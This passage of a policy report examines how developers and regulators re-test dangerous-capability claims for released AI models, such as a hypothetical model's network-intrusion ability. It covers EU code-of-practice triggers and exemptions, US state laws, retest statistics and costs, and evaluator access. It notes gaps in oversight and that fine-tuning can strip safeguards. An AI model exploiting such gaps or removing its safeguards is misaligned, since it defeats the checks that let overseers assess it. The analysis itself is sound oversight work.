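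On 5 November, METR published an outside opinion on the models that the August report covered, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. METR had read a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

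The review shows that an outside organisation can reopen a capability claim even when the model has not changed, but that this can take months. METR's conclusion appeared 113 days after the coverage date, by which time Anthropic had already released newer models. The delay mattered less because METR agreed that the actual risk was low. If METR had disagreed about the risk too, people would have been using the models for nearly four months based on a mistaken assessment.

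Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its current threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because a doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

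Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other where research is heading. A company that declares a threshold met in advance can prepare its safeguards before a dangerous model exists, which is better than waiting for a test to prove the danger. But someone who relies on a capability claim can't tell from this forecast about future models whether models already in use have the ability. METR's review suggests that the July models may have had it.

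### Evidence about models already in use

These cases show several ways companies revise their conclusions, but none is a repeat capability test of a released model with unchanged weights. Astra moved up to Critical after more testing, but before its release. AISI's higher scores for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint. Anthropic lowered its confidence about misalignment because of incidents and declared its research threshold met because of a forecast. METR's review comes closest because it covered the models as they were on a particular date, but it examined Anthropic's evidence about research automation rather than a single task like M's.

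A real retest of M would need to keep the weights fixed and change the methods. The developer would have to identify the checkpoint, give the date of the earlier test, and list the scaffolds and other techniques that had appeared since. It would report the token budget and number of attempts for both tests. It would also rerun January's methods alongside the new ones, because otherwise a change in the testing environment could look like an improvement in elicitation.

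Publishing retests that confirm a claim is as important as publishing those that overturn one. Readers would overestimate how often claims fail if companies published only the retests that overturned them. If companies published no retests, readers couldn't tell a claim that had been confirmed through three rounds of new methods from one that nobody had examined since the model's release. Anthropic could conveniently include this information in its Risk Reports, in a table of perhaps two pages that gives the date of each available model's last full assessment, the largest token budget used and the newest scaffold tried.

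## What do laws and codes require?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own safety policies, but a company can't change the law. Europe has the most detailed rules on when a developer must re-examine a released model. They cover several events after which neither company's policy would require a new test of Model M.

### The code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't specify how often to test. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission (2025) published that July.

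The code is voluntary. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show this in some other way.

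Even a company that signs and follows the code may not comply with the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the code also informs how the Commission judges the methods of companies that haven't signed.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety and security chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reprinted with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria.

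### Light tests at points the developer chooses

Measure 1.2 of the code requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at appropriate trigger points throughout a model's life. Signatories can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances such as access to tools. M's developer could, for example, commit to a light test every three months and whenever the price of 100 million tokens halves.

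These are only examples, and the developer decides which to use. If it defined its trigger points by training compute alone, none would ever apply to an unchanged M. But each signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework, and must give an unredacted copy to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of approving the framework. The AI Office could then ask why a company that sells access to fixed weights has no trigger based on time.

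The light tests also don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, which include state-of-the-art elicitation. A developer could satisfy the wording of Measure 1.2 by rerunning January's prompts and scaffold on M every three months, although such a test could reveal almost nothing new.

Between tests, signatories must monitor how people use the model. The code suggests bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, known malware and social media, similar to what Goemans and colleagues recommend. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders therefore have a good chance of finding a better way to elicit M,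 and M's developer is unlikely to be able to keep the result quiet.

If the light tests, the monitoring or an incident suggests a problem, the developer must widen its assessment or repeat the full process. The code does not specify a score that triggers this requirement.

### Five grounds for a new report

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office. In the report, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, for weak elicitation, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For M, that list would resemble the records of possible defeaters that the developer could write in January.

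Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds.

| Example in the code | Kind of trigger | What it could mean for M |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has come about | Whatever the developer chose | M averages 7 steps in a light test |
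| The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more inference compute | Further training, new tools or larger token budgets | The developer lets customers fine-tune M |
| The model's use, or the way people build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially | New conditions of use | A security company builds M into an automated attack simulator |
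| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Incident | Model N breaks into a real company |
| Developments have materially undermined the tests' validity outside the laboratory, materially improved evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate | Test fault, new elicitation method or comparable model's result | Someone finds that a server in the January test never started |

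Elapsed time is not among the examples, because the code deals with it in a separate six-month rule.

The example about inaccurate assessments is the broadest, and it covers the two events that neither company's policy addressed. The February scaffold's 4.9x gain on harmless tasks suggests that January's assessment no longer describes what an attacker can do with M. Nobody was harmed or nearly harmed when Model N succeeded on the simulated network, so that success isn't an incident. It would count under this example only if it cast real doubt on M's assessment, as it would if N were weaker than M.

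In either case the developer decides whether the effect is material, so a company that wants to avoid redoing an assessment can set a high threshold. That would be harder if it had listed a specific condition in advance, such as "a public scaffold with a gain above 2x", because such a condition is either met or not.

An update requires a full assessment, but the developer needn't repeat the parts that are still appropriate. If one server in a test's network was broken, the developer can repair the network and rerun that test without redoing its work on biological weapons.

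The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment and the report before it offers the changed version. M's developer would therefore have to reassess M before letting customers fine-tune it in May. For other developments, the code requires the developer only to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. A price cut is harder to classify because it doesn't alter the model. The developer could argue that the report can follow later, although attackers benefit as soon as the price falls.

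### The six-month update

If a model is among its provider's most capable on the market, the provider must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. The update must rest on the full assessment process and include a log of what has changed and why. There are three exemptions:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update.
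2. The provider will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk identified.

The six-month rule might not apply to M even if none of these does, because its developer may well have released a stronger model by July. The code doesn't specify how many models count as "amongst" the most capable. If M no longer counts, no scheduled update is due, even if thousands of customers still use it. A company that released a clearly better model every five months might never have to do a scheduled update for any of them.

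This saves work, but it is safe only if the new model is at least as capable as M at every dangerous task and M's safeguards are no weaker than the new model's. The same is true of Anthropic's grouped Risk Reports.

### When has an unchanged model changed?

People can learn to do more with a model whose weights have not changed, and the developer may have no way to know this without a new test. A second report on the same model could therefore differ from the first, even though the exemption for unchanged models seems sensible.

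Suppose M is still its developer's best model in July. Nobody has trained it further or given it new tools, and the developer wants to use the exemption. Its evidence about M's capabilities is the January assessment, in which M completed 4.5 steps on average. M would complete 7 with the scaffolds available in July, but nobody at the company has tried them. The exemption depends on a fact that the developer can establish only by running the test it wants to skip.

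Whether the exemption applies depends on what "capabilities" means. If capabilities are already present in the weights, a new scaffold reveals them without changing them. The exemption would then cover every model with unchanged weights indefinitely, as long as its propensities and affordances also stayed the same. The six-month rule would mostly affect models the developer had altered, which it already has to reassess before releasing the altered version.

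If a capability is instead what people can get a model to do with current methods, it changes as the methods improve, and the exemption is much narrower. Several parts of the code favour this reading. It defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained". Its recitals, the introductory principles, direct signatories to consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, and to interpret every measure in light of the code's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. These passages don't settle the question, but the other reading would make the six-month rule nearly redundant, which is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

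The word "affordances" could narrow the exemption further. Under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", an appendix lists access to tools and computing power, the ability to run many copies in parallel, the number of users, interactions with other AI systems, and the balance between attackers and defenders. The code doesn't separate the affordances from the other sources. If all of these items are affordances, hardly any popular model goes six months without a change in one of them, and the exemption almost never applies. But M's developer could argue that a growing number of skilled attackers is one of the "other" sources, and so doesn't affect the exemption.

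The exemption also depends on whether the model has changed, not on whether the provider knows it has. A developer that relied on it in July and was wrong was probably never exempt. A careful developer would therefore want evidence, which the light tests under Measure 1.2 could provide. The developer has good reason to use the exemption if M still gets through about 4.5 steps in June with the best current scaffolds, but an update is due if M gets through 7.

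The five grounds close part of the gap, because the exemptions apply only to the scheduled update. M's developer can't ignore the February scaffold just because M's weights are the same. The grounds also apply to older models that are no longer among the company's best.

However, they all depend on the developer having reasonable grounds to believe that something has gone wrong. A series of small improvements may never provide such grounds, even if together they use up M's margin. Methods that attackers keep secret don't provide them either. A scheduled test with new methods would catch the slow gains and might rediscover some of the secret methods, but the exemption can remove that test.

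The code allows but doesn't require a developer to close this gap by including a time limit among the conditions under which its justification no longer holds. For example, the developer might write that its claim about M lapses if nobody has tested M with new elicitation methods for eight months. If eight months passed without such testing, the condition would be met and the developer would owe an update, whatever the exemption means.

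When an update is due, the code's standard for elicitation makes it difficult for the developer to reuse old results on the ground that it needn't duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Full evaluations must use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match what the relevant attackers could do, so a scaffold that met this standard in January may not meet it in July. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a full retest of M would take about a month.

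### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office does not appear to have published an interpretation of the exemption. Its guidance so far has dealt with related parts of the code. On 17 July 2026 it discussed monitoring after release with a taskforce of signatories, including how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information would help M's developer notice new uses, but it wouldn't show whether the exemption applies to a model with no warning signs.

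At the same meeting, the AI Office was stricter about policies that let a company relax its safeguards because other models already pose similar risks. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, in Digital Magazin, reports that the Office considers such clauses acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. M's developer therefore couldn't easily answer a failed claim by arguing that model N is just as dangerous.

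The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal study of the code's rules on who manages risk within a company. These rules matter here because somebody has to decide whether a development is "material". One way to satisfy them is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. The executive deciding whether M needs another month of testing would then have no sales that depend on the answer.

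Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

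Within the month, the AI Office used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

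The AI Office could use these powers to challenge a weak claim to the exemption. It could ask M's developer for the evidence that M had not changed, and the developer would risk a fine if its answer was incorrect or misleading. If the only evidence was the January assessment, the AI Office could run its own tests of M with newer scaffolds.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI became enforceable in 2026 for new models but won't be enforceable until 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Enforcement will therefore come last for the oldest models on the market, whose assessments have had the most time to go out of date.

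The AI Office also has to notice that a new method matters, or rely on providers to report it. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a technical foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. They also wanted the Office to issue guidance continually as the technology changed, and the Commission to review the chapter regularly, such as every two years.

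Martino Lena's main criticism is that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She argues that nobody compels them to disclose that these are decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible but leave them to providers. Her criticism only partly applies to companies that have signed the code, which must justify their trigger points, list the conditions under which their claims would no longer hold and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office.

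The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outsider might never learn that M's developer had used the exemption, or on what evidence. GovAI finds that in biological risk, even regulators can see little of how providers monitor and respond to new findings after release.

### Is a six-month rule based on risk?

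A draft of the code would have required companies to report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. Industry objected that this requirement was not based on risk, and preferred rules about outcomes that would let companies choose the methods that suit each model. The final code requires these framework assessments every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework is inadequate, but keeps the six-month interval for Model Reports.

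The objection is partly correct, because a single interval can't suit every margin. If elicitation improves by 4x a year, six months is too long for a claim with a 1.5x margin and much shorter than necessary for a claim with a 6x margin. A rule based purely on risk would set a separate reassessment date for each claim.

To set those dates, however, a developer has to know its margin and how fast elicitation is improving, and it seldom knows either. Without these numbers, a rule that requires reassessment only when the risk has risen depends on the developer noticing the rise, while a fixed date requires reassessment regardless. This is the best argument for a schedule, and also why the exemption for unchanged models is a mistake if developers read it broadly.

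The code also partly accommodates the objection. Its recitals make the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, the six-month rule covers only a provider's most capable models, and providers don't have to repeat work that is still appropriate. Six months is not an unusual burden either, since Anthropic and Microsoft chose similar intervals for themselves.

Supporters of the code also want results that outsiders can measure. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code gives companies a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. A deadline helps because the AI Office can easily see whether a company has missed it. But as with Anthropic's Risk Reports, M's developer could try to meet the deadline by restating January's results, so the AI Office would also have to check the date and methods of the underlying tests.

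### California and New York

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code's safety chapter might shape expectations for AI developers worldwide. California and New York have not adopted the rule about unchanged models. Their frontier AI laws focus on a company's framework and on new or modified models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must include the criteria that trigger updates to it. The developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version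 of an existing one.

Neither duty requires a new test of M. The annual review covers the company's procedures, so a developer could complete it without running any model. The report is due only for a new or modified model, and an outsider's scaffold doesn't modify M. The law leaves it to the developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so a voluntary commitment in that framework to retest M every six months would become a legal duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to leave such commitments out, and a company can keep its legal framework narrower than its voluntary policy.

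The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. M's developer might break this rule if it kept repeating its January claim after its own staff had watched M complete the intrusion in 12% of attempts. But the rule doesn't require the developer to retest M, and if nobody had done so, the developer could more easily say that it had acted in good faith.

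California also requires large developers to give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal that a model in use at the company has become more dangerous, but the requirement doesn't cover what customers or thieves could do with M.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it now requires developers to publish a framework, review it yearly, and produce a report for each new or substantially modified model. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Someone may reconsider a claim about the model after an incident report, but neither state requires a new capability test.

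The table compares the rules as they would apply to M if its weights stayed the same.

| Rule | Legal force | What requires another look | Would an unchanged M need a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 1.2 | Voluntary; a way to comply with Article 55, enforceable since 2 August 2026 for new models | Trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies | A light test, if one of the chosen points applies |
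| EU code, Measure 7.6, five grounds | Same | Reasonable grounds to believe that the safety justification is materially undermined | Yes, where the old test is no longer appropriate |
| EU code, Measure 7.6, scheduled update | Same | Six months, for a provider's most capable models | Not if an exemption applies; otherwise where the old test is no longer appropriate |
| EU code, Measure 1.3 | Same | 12 months, or earlier doubts about the framework | No, the assessment concerns the framework |
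| California, SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Yearly framework review; new or substantially modified model | No, unless the developer's own framework promises one |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Yearly framework review; new or substantially modified model | No, unless the developer's own framework promises one |

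## How can a claim be re-tested at lower cost?

When a rule or trigger calls for a new test of Model M, a lighter test can show whether the full assessment is needed, provided the developer decides beforehand which results would require it. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, used a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model needed a comprehensive one.

### The light test

A light test should use the same small set of tasks each time, so that the developer can compare results from different months. McFadyen and colleagues chose a fixed set of up to 100 tasks for each of their main benchmarks. They warn that scores on these subsets aren't directly comparable with published scores, so M's developer should compare each result only with M's own January result on the same tasks.

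Re-testing is very cheap when the tasks are short. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on construction-finance work, has 40 tasks, each attempted five times. The 200 attempts use about 10 million tokens in total, which would cost roughly $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5 or $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. A single attempt at M's intrusion can use ten times as many tokens as all 200 combined.

M's light test must therefore get more information from each attempt, and partial credit is the easiest way. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long tasks, with three hours allowed for each task. On the 30 tasks that required a model to work out how a program behaved and reproduce it, the average score was 0.22 when only a complete solution counted and 0.65 with partial credit.

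For M, partial credit means counting the steps it completes. Suppose the light test consists of ten attempts at the intrusion, costs $2,000, and triggers a full assessment if M completes an average of at least 7 steps per attempt. If M still fails 18% of steps, as in January, the test gives a false alarm about 8% of the time. If February's scaffold has cut the failure rate to about 8%, the test detects the change almost 90% of the time. It would miss a smaller gain, equivalent to doubling effective compute, more than half the time, so the developer should also look for a gradual rise in the average over several light tests.

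The developer could save more by stopping attempts that are likely to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of an attempt whether it will succeed, and halts it once the predictor's confidence is high enough. On three benchmarks, this saved many tokens and largely preserved each agent's score. Stopping early is risky for an inability claim, because the successes that would disprove the claim may come late. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 42% of solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second. A predictor trained on older agents might also halt attempts that would have succeeded with a new scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used a safer rule, ending an attempt when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

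### What to keep from the first assessment

A retest compares M's new results with its January results, so the developer has to be able to reproduce the January test, which first requires access to the same weights. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

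The weights the assessors tested may differ from the ones customers use. Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and at least some fine-tuning to reduce refusals. If January's team tested such a version of M, the developer has to keep it alongside the released one. Otherwise M might score lower in July only because the released version refuses to attack the network. A thief could immediately misuse the version tested in January, so it needs at least as much protection as the released weights.

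| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, prompts and tools, with version numbers | The developer needs them to repeat January's method |
| A copy of the simulated network and the scoring code | A software update on one server can make a step easier or impossible |
| Limits on tokens, turns and time, and the reasoning settings | A looser limit can look like a new ability |
| Rules on feedback and repeated answers | Both can raise the score |
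| Any model used as a grader | A different grader may be stricter |
| Full transcripts, with a running token count | The developer can re-score old attempts and look for faults |

*Transect* (2026), a paper on long evaluations of AI agents, points out that a final score hides abandoned strategies, recoveries from mistakes and attempts to game the test. The transcripts show all of these. The running token count also shows what the result would have been at any smaller budget. If M completed the network after 40 million tokens, the attempt would have succeeded with a limit of 50 million and failed with a limit of 30 million. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves of performance against tokens this way, without running the models separately at each budget.

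### Changing one thing at a time

If M scores higher in July than in January, the cause could be the new scaffold, a change in the test software or easier tasks. METR had to separate such causes when it replaced its own test software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect and updated its tasks at the same time. It ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both programs in each case. The table shows the 50% time horizons for OpenAI's o3.

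| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new software shortened o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks, and switching to the new tasks then lengthened it by 41. Comparing only the first and last results would show just the net gain of 25 minutes. The confidence intervals of these horizons overlap widely, but METR also compared o3's success rates task by task and found that it did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. The effect of one change can therefore depend on the other, so running all four combinations of software and tasks is worthwhile if the developer can afford it.

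M's developer would first repeat January's method on January's network as a control, then try the new scaffold on the same network, and finally move to a new network. Suppose the July results are as follows.

| Method | Network | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| January's | January's | 4.6 |
| New scaffold | January's | 10.4 |
| New scaffold | New | 8.1 |
| January's | New | 3.5 |

The control is close to January's 4.5, so the test environment probably hasn't changed. The new scaffold more than doubles the step count on both networks, so its advantage is probably not specific to the old network. Both methods do worse on the new network because it is harder. If the developer had run only the new scaffold on the new network, it would have underestimated M's gain on the task in the claim.

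Using a new network also guards against over-tuning, because a team that spends weeks adjusting a scaffold on January's network may end up with a scaffold that works only there. METR avoids this by choosing and adjusting its scaffold on a small development set, then measuring the model on separate tasks.

Running a prepared solution can check a test's setup without using any tokens. Li and colleagues accepted a task only if such a solution achieved full marks on it. M's developer can likewise run a scripted attack through the network before each test, which would reveal a server that had failed to start.

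### How many attempts support "under 5%"?

If M's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that n failures still allow at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten failures, this gives a limit of about 26%, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. To support "under 5%", the developer needs 59 attempts without a success, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. January's 50 attempts were nine too few, and the developer can't add nine from July to reach 59 if the method has changed.

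The table gives the number for other limits, along with the cost at M's assumed price of $200 per attempt and at $664, which Li and colleagues estimate for an average task that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to solve.

| Claimed limit | Attempts needed, all failures | Cost at $200 | Cost at $664 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | $2,000 | $6,600 |
| 10% | 29 | $5,800 | $19,300 |
| 5% | 59 | $11,800 | $39,200 |
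| 3% | 99 | $19,800 | $65,700 |
| 1% | 299 | $59,800 | $198,500 |

Evaluators usually make far fewer attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, and AISI averaged five for newer models on its short cyber exercises. So few attempts are reasonable for an average over many tasks, but five failures in five attempts at one task are still consistent with a true success rate of 45%.

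A single success in 59 attempts doesn't prove the claim false. At M's January rate of about 0.2%, there is a 10% chance of seeing at least one. The developer would need seven or more successes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 5%, so one to six successes neither confirm nor refute the claim. When deciding on safeguards, an undecided result should be treated as a failed claim, because the developer has not shown that the rate is below 5%.

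The developer can plan for an occasional success by making 93 attempts and allowing one success, but it has to choose this design in advance. If it plans 59 attempts and extends the test to 93 only after seeing a success, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Refuting a claim takes far fewer attempts than supporting it. If February's scaffold has raised M's success rate to 7%, the first success comes after about 14 attempts on average, and the developer can stop there if its plan allows no successes. A true claim takes many attempts to support when the actual rate is close to the claimed limit. With a true rate of 2%, M has only a 30% chance of failing 59 times in a row.

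All of these numbers assume independent attempts at one defined task. Testing a claim about corporate networks in general would require many different networks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If M's attempts on any one network likewise tended to all succeed or all fail, 59 failures spread over six networks would count as little more than six observations, which could not rule out a success rate as high as 39%.

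### When every attempt is expensive

Published costs per attempt vary widely. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt at a cyber task, and at most $60. At the average price, 59 attempts would cost about $590. Li and colleagues estimate that Astra cost an average of $397 per task, or $30,581 for one pass through all 77 tasks. At that rate, 59 passes would cost about $1.8 million.

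The Astra estimates use public list prices and ignore discounts for text the model has already processed, so a developer running its own model would probably pay less. But almost every attempt in an inability test fails, and failures cost more than successes because they use up the whole budget. Astra's solved tasks cost $101 on average, less than a sixth of the average for unsolved tasks.

The best way to save money is to make 59 attempts only at the task the claim names, and a few at every other task. Cutting the budget per attempt would also save money, since the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending in the tests by Li and colleagues, but it would remove the successes that come late in an attempt.

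Re-testing also takes staff time. METR's roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

Cost can also be part of the claim. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a model may have an ability but show it inconsistently, so that the main barrier for some attackers is paying for enough attempts. It proposes measuring the expected cost per success. At $200 per attempt, a 5% success rate means $4,000 per success, four times the budget of the technical non-expert in M's claim. This average can mislead, since an attacker with $1,000 could succeed by luck, but it immediately shows how a price cut or a better scaffold weakens the claim.

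### Who should run the retest?

The developer should run the light tests, since it has the weights and the January records and can start the same day. Outsiders have an advantage in a full assessment because they don't sell M and have no earlier conclusion to defend.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can query the model and a version of it without refusal training, read the model's reasoning, and switch off its safety filters. At the second, they can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities for each token. At the third, they get access to the model's internal workings and to the company's full test reports, transcripts and scaffold design.

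A retest of M needs a mix of access levels. Evaluators can try a new scaffold with first-level access to the model, but to run the control they also need January's scaffold and records, which Charnock and colleagues place at the third level. If the claim covers people who might steal the weights, and who could then fine-tune them, evaluators also need second-level access. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to combine levels, so M's developer could share its records without exposing the model's internals.

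Evaluators also need stable access to the same weights after newer models replace them. An ordinary customer account is not suitable. Its usage limits may not allow enough attempts, since 59 attempts for M could take 5.9 billion tokens, and its safeguards can hide what the model can do.

Companies should find it easier to give evaluators time after a launch than before one. Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is rarely long enough to build a new scaffold or repeat failed tests. Companies worry that longer evaluations will delay a release, but M is already on sale. The remaining objections are security and staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

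### After a claim fails

If M runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still change what users can do with it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, if a model needed stronger protections than the company could provide immediately, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model for the dangerous subject, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one until the full protections were ready.

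Because the claim depends on a token budget, M's developer could instead limit how many tokens an unverified customer may spend on security work, and keep the full budget for security companies it has verified. It should also search its records back to February, when the scaffold appeared, for customers who may already have used M in an attack.

The developer should start closer monitoring as soon as the light test's result crosses the threshold, without waiting for the full assessment, which takes about a month. Closer monitoring is cheap and easy to reverse, so little is lost if the alarm turns out to be false.

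Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would delete weights it couldn't protect from theft only as a last resort. Deletion would make any later retest impossible, and it wouldn't affect copies that somebody had already stolen. The policy's milder alternative, moving the weights to an isolated network, would keep retesting possible.

### Weights that anyone can download

If M's developer had published the weights in January, none of these responses would be available in July, because nobody can recall openly released weights. Refusal training wouldn't help much either. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that safeguards might be unable to pass the policy's tests once weights were public, because fine-tuning can probably remove those safeguards easily.

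A retest is still useful to other people. Companies can use it to learn which kinds of attack to prepare for, and the developer can see how much its last assessment underestimated the model and allow a larger margin for error before the next release. Open weights are also easier to retest, since anyone can keep an exact copy and no company can retire it. The price may be low too. Running Tencent's open model Hy4 cost Li and colleagues an estimated $3.71 per task, or about $220 for 59 attempts.

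Because a later test can't undo the release, the margin has to be larger at the start. It has to last until attackers switch to something better. If that takes three years and elicitation improves by 4x a year, the margin has to be 64x. Developers can't measure a 64x margin with any confidence, so before release they should also fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, with at least the resources a serious attacker would have, and check whether the claim still holds.

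A developer could also offer the model on its own servers for some months, retest it with the methods outsiders have found, and only then publish the weights. Two recent releases left too little time for even a month-long assessment. According to Li and colleagues, Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its July 2026 launch, and GLM-5.3's came out 14 days after its August launch.
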